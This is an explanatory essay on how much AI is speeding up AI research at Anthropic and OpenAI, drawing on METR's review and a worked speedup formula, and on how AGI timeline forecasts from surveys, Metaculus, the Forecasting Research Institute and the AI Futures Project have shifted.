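METR had access to a private version of the August report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate of acceleration in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's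 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

However, the two organisations were partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR compared the present with the past. Suppose the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without that contribution the pace would be 1.2, so AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The true ratio would be somewhat higher, because Anthropic was already getting some help from AI in the earlier period. METR's estimate of a doubling can therefore be correct even if AI has not doubled the speed of research.

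METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

OpenAI also describes a larger role for people than "automation" might suggest. In September it wrote that "people still set our research priorities", and Pachocki attributes only a smaller part of the recent fall in pretraining loss to automation. OpenAI's researchers might be getting less help from AI than Anthropic's, but pretraining loss doesn't reflect any help AI gives with reinforcement learning.

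None of the published evidence shows that the acceleration sustains itself. The definition from Cunningham and his co-authors requires progress to speed up without growth in outside inputs, but Anthropic's models improved while the company was using more computing power. AI can cause most of an acceleration that would still fade if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### From twelvefold help to a twofold gain

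METR gives two reasons for the gap between the reported 12-fold increase in Anthropic employees' productivity and the mere doubling of the company's progress. It considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's second reason, that an improvement for individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The formula for partly automated work, introduced with *AI 2027*, shows how large the difference between individual and company gains could be.

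If AI makes a share f of the work 12 times faster, the formula gives an overall gain of

1 / (1 − f + f/12)

Setting this equal to 2 gives f = 6/11, or about 55%. This is only an illustration, because the 12 is the employees' own estimate of their productivity and nobody has measured f. The same calculation gives the share that would correspond to other overall gains:

| Share of the work that goes 12 times faster | Overall gain |
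|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 55% | 2 times |
| 73% | 3 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times |
| 100% | 12 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore consistent with AI doing anywhere from a quarter to almost three-quarters of the work. In the 55% case, work that used to take 100 days now takes about 50. AI does its share in less than five days, and the other 45 days go to things it doesn't speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish or deciding which result to believe.

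Making AI still faster at the same tasks would hardly help. If AI handles 55% of the work, raising the speedup on that part from 6 to 12 times increases the overall speedup only from about 1.8 to 2 times. Employees could truthfully report that their productivity on those tasks had doubled within a few months, while the company's overall progress sped up by less than 10%. Extending AI to 80% of the work would help far more, raising the overall speedup from 2 to almost 4 times.

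Further acceleration therefore depends largely on whether AI can take over the parts of the work that people and slow experiments still delay. METR saw no evidence that a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that assessment, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

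## How forecasts changed after GPT-4

Within a week of METR's report on Anthropic, some forecasters had changed their predicted dates for superhuman AI by several years. Forecasts had also changed a lot around the time of GPT-4. AI researchers and users of the forecasting site Metaculus answered nearly the same questions before and after its release, so comparing their answers gives a rough idea of what they learned from the model.

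### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, the group that studied jumps in other technologies, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues four times since 2016. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It also asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation. Respondents assume that science continues without disruption. The table gives the year by which their combined forecast reaches a 50% chance:

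| When they answered | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the round that ended a few months before ChatGPT came out. In 2016, researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2061. By the 2022 round it was only two years earlier, even though GPT-3 had come out in between. It then moved 12 years earlier in about fourteen months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in those months, so the survey can't separate their effects. AI Impacts had also widened the sample from two venues to six, although it kept the questions nearly identical. The researchers were very uncertain throughout. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports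 the 2023 round, they gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task as early as 2027.

The two columns are hard to reconcile. Every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the latest round it is 56 years later. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. The choice of question therefore changes the forecast more than three times as much as everything that happened in AI between the summer of 2022 and the end of 2024 did.

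The answers in the latest survey round predate GPT-5 and every model since, although AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. About 10% of the researchers it invited responded. AI Impacts also thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in these venues.

### What Metaculus users expected

Metaculus combines its users' predictions into one forecast and lets them revise at any time. It has two long-running questions about AGI. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a Turing test, interpret ambiguous pronouns, do well on the maths section of the SAT, a US college admission test, and learn an old Atari game from limited play. The requirements for the "first general AI system" are harder. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists them as a Turing test, robotic abilities, and high scores on MMLU and the programming benchmark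 APPS, all at once. The robotic test is to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for first general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 | Mid-2025 | About 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The middle row comes from *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), published ten days after GPT-4's release. The last row comes from Metaculus's list of questions, where about 1,800 people had made forecasts on the weaker question and 1,900 on the stronger one.

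GPT-4 explains only a small part of the total shift on the weaker question. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. The 2020 median must therefore have been around 2051, and most of the drop had happened by October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Metaculus users seem to have reacted to earlier models that many of the surveyed researchers had discounted. On the stronger question, the median moved by about seven years in the five months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

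The median date for weak AGI then moved three years later, to about where it had been before ChatGPT. This is poor evidence that forecasters had become less impressed with AI, because the median had to move later once mid-2025 passed and nobody had met the conditions. Someone also has to run these particular tests on one system and publish the results, which companies have little reason to do. As Leong pointed out, the dates are for when such a system is publicly known, which may be some time after it exists. The median date for strong AGI stayed almost the same, so the expected gap between the two shrank from about eight years to four.

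### A case for less than 1%

Some people saw GPT-4 and concluded that AGI was still far away. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance of it arriving in the next twenty years at 0.4%. They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI, though the paper doesn't represent the company's beliefs.

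The bar they used was high. By 2043, AI had to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and do it at scale. They listed ten things that would have to happen and estimated each one's probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% |
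| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't | 90% |
| War doesn't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't | 95% |

Multiplying the ten gives 0.4%.

Success at one step should make the others more likely, since an AI that could do most intellectual work would help to design cheaper chips and better robots. The probabilities can still be multiplied as long as each one takes the earlier successes into account, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that theirs do. They assume, for example, that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today, but would also be more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it.

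The objection applies better to the numbers. Suppose that once the algorithms exist, each of the next four steps has an 80% chance. The total probability is then 0.6 × 0.8⁴ × 0.38, or about 9%, where 0.38 is the combined chance of avoiding all five delays. That is 23 times their estimate, but still below the 10% they had said would be hard to exceed. The effect of the delays also depends on when the earlier steps happen. If cheap AGI were in wide use by 2033, a war in 2038 couldn't stop it from arriving by 2043. I think this dependence is easy to underestimate when estimating ten probabilities one at a time.

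In their appendix on GPT-4, they grant that it was already superhuman in some ways and general in others, since it could learn a new task from a prompt. But it couldn't learn continuously and had little ability to plan, reflect or search. They thought further scaling would be slow and expensive, and that the GPT approach would not reach AGI without new breakthroughs. A system that called GPT-4 a thousand times a second to compare lines of thought could cost over $100,000 an hour, at least 4,000 times their limit.

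Part of this is now out of date. Reasoning models plan and search much better than GPT-4. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues mention, a 4,000-fold gap would close in about six years. The point about continuous learning still holds.

### The range of dates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. Its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives the experts' median forecast for AGI as 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, said 2047. Under the report's definition, AGI arrives only when AI does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and most of the panel agrees that it has arrived.

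The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (half of 80%), and the date at which it reaches 50% must be later.

In October the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, using a looser definition of AGI based on a well-educated person. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Just over half thought it would require a fundamental discovery. The poll is small and may not be representative, but it suggests that researchers now disagree about whether AGI already exists, as well as when it might arrive.

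### From 2027 to 2030 and back

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was already 2028 when the project published the *AI 2027* scenario. He considered 2027 the most likely year, but the chance of much later dates pushed his median later.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported Kokotajlo's own forecast as "around 2030". In August 2026 the project said its dates had become slightly earlier.

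The large revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means that a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

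METR's report was the largest reason, because its estimates imply that Anthropic is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive one, the chance of reaching 1.7 by November 2026 had been less than 4%. The group had lowered its estimate of the speedup in December, but the speedup now seemed to have arrived about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

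Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning this into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
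| Keep only the model's simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, and errors in that evidence would affect several of them at once. The last method has a further problem. If a model gave the present a very low probability, something in the model is probably wrong, and the few futures that match the present may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the model gave later dates.

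The result depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If the true figure were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Forecasters would then have little reason to move any date earlier.

The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although its authors call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. If companies did pause, slow progress in 2027 would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

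Others who took METR's findings seriously were more cautious about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. He thought anyone shocked by the report should have changed their mind months earlier, since the AI companies had been describing the same acceleration. Christiano, who had argued for a slow takeoff and now sits on OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of a government falling that soon an outlier, and reports a consensus, even among the people most worried about such risks, that they are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

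### How earlier forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, so a year of the scenario's progress had taken about 18 months in reality. In July, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

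A scenario can be behind on most measures and ahead on one. The February figure combines many quantities, while the claim of being five months ahead in November concerns only how much AI speeds up its own development. That speedup matters most to the scenario, but it is much harder to measure than a benchmark score.

Most other forecasters expected too little from the models. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own projections from March 2025 were also too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggest that the median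 expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

Researchers' earlier forecasts have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 2016 survey, in which 352 experts correctly expected AI to be able to write high-school history essays by 2023. Their only mistake in one group of forecasts was being 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by then. Asterisk was less impressed with the 2022 survey. On Metaculus, forecasts on AI questions that closed by mid-2023 were only slightly better than chance. They had an average score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of the same kind, according to Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind the 2043 contest.

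Public predictions about AI's effects have more often been too early than too late. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions by September. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal in the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. But the pattern fits the rest of the evidence, in which people have tended to underestimate how well models would do on tests and to expect them to change jobs too early.

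### Definitions and different readings of the trend

Some of the most striking disagreements are largely about definitions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that someone would invent the algorithms for AGI by 2043, close to the surveyed researchers' 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. Their overall estimate for AGI by 2043 was only 0.4%, mainly because they also required low costs, robots, mass production and no serious delay. They put the chance of such a delay from regulation or AI itself at 37%, whereas the AI Futures Project assumed in its forecast that nobody would deliberately slow down.

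In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of them less than ten years after it becomes able to. Asked when AI will transform office work, he could reasonably answer "2034" or "the 2040s", depending on whether the question is about what AI can do or what it is used for.

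Definitions explain much less of the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. The panel defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Beating top experts at virtually everything, as the project's white-collar AI must, is at least as hard, yet the project gives it a 35% to 65% chance of happening before 2028. The panel answered six months before METR's report, and its members would need time to agree that AGI had arrived, but these differences probably explain only a few years of a gap of more than twenty.

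Most of that gap therefore comes from different readings of the same trend. A median of 2050 makes sense if progress soon slows, or if success on tests doesn't translate well to whole occupations. The project expects AI to contribute more and more to research, so that each advance brings the next one sooner. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and differs from the project only over whether the chance for 2027 is slightly above or below half.
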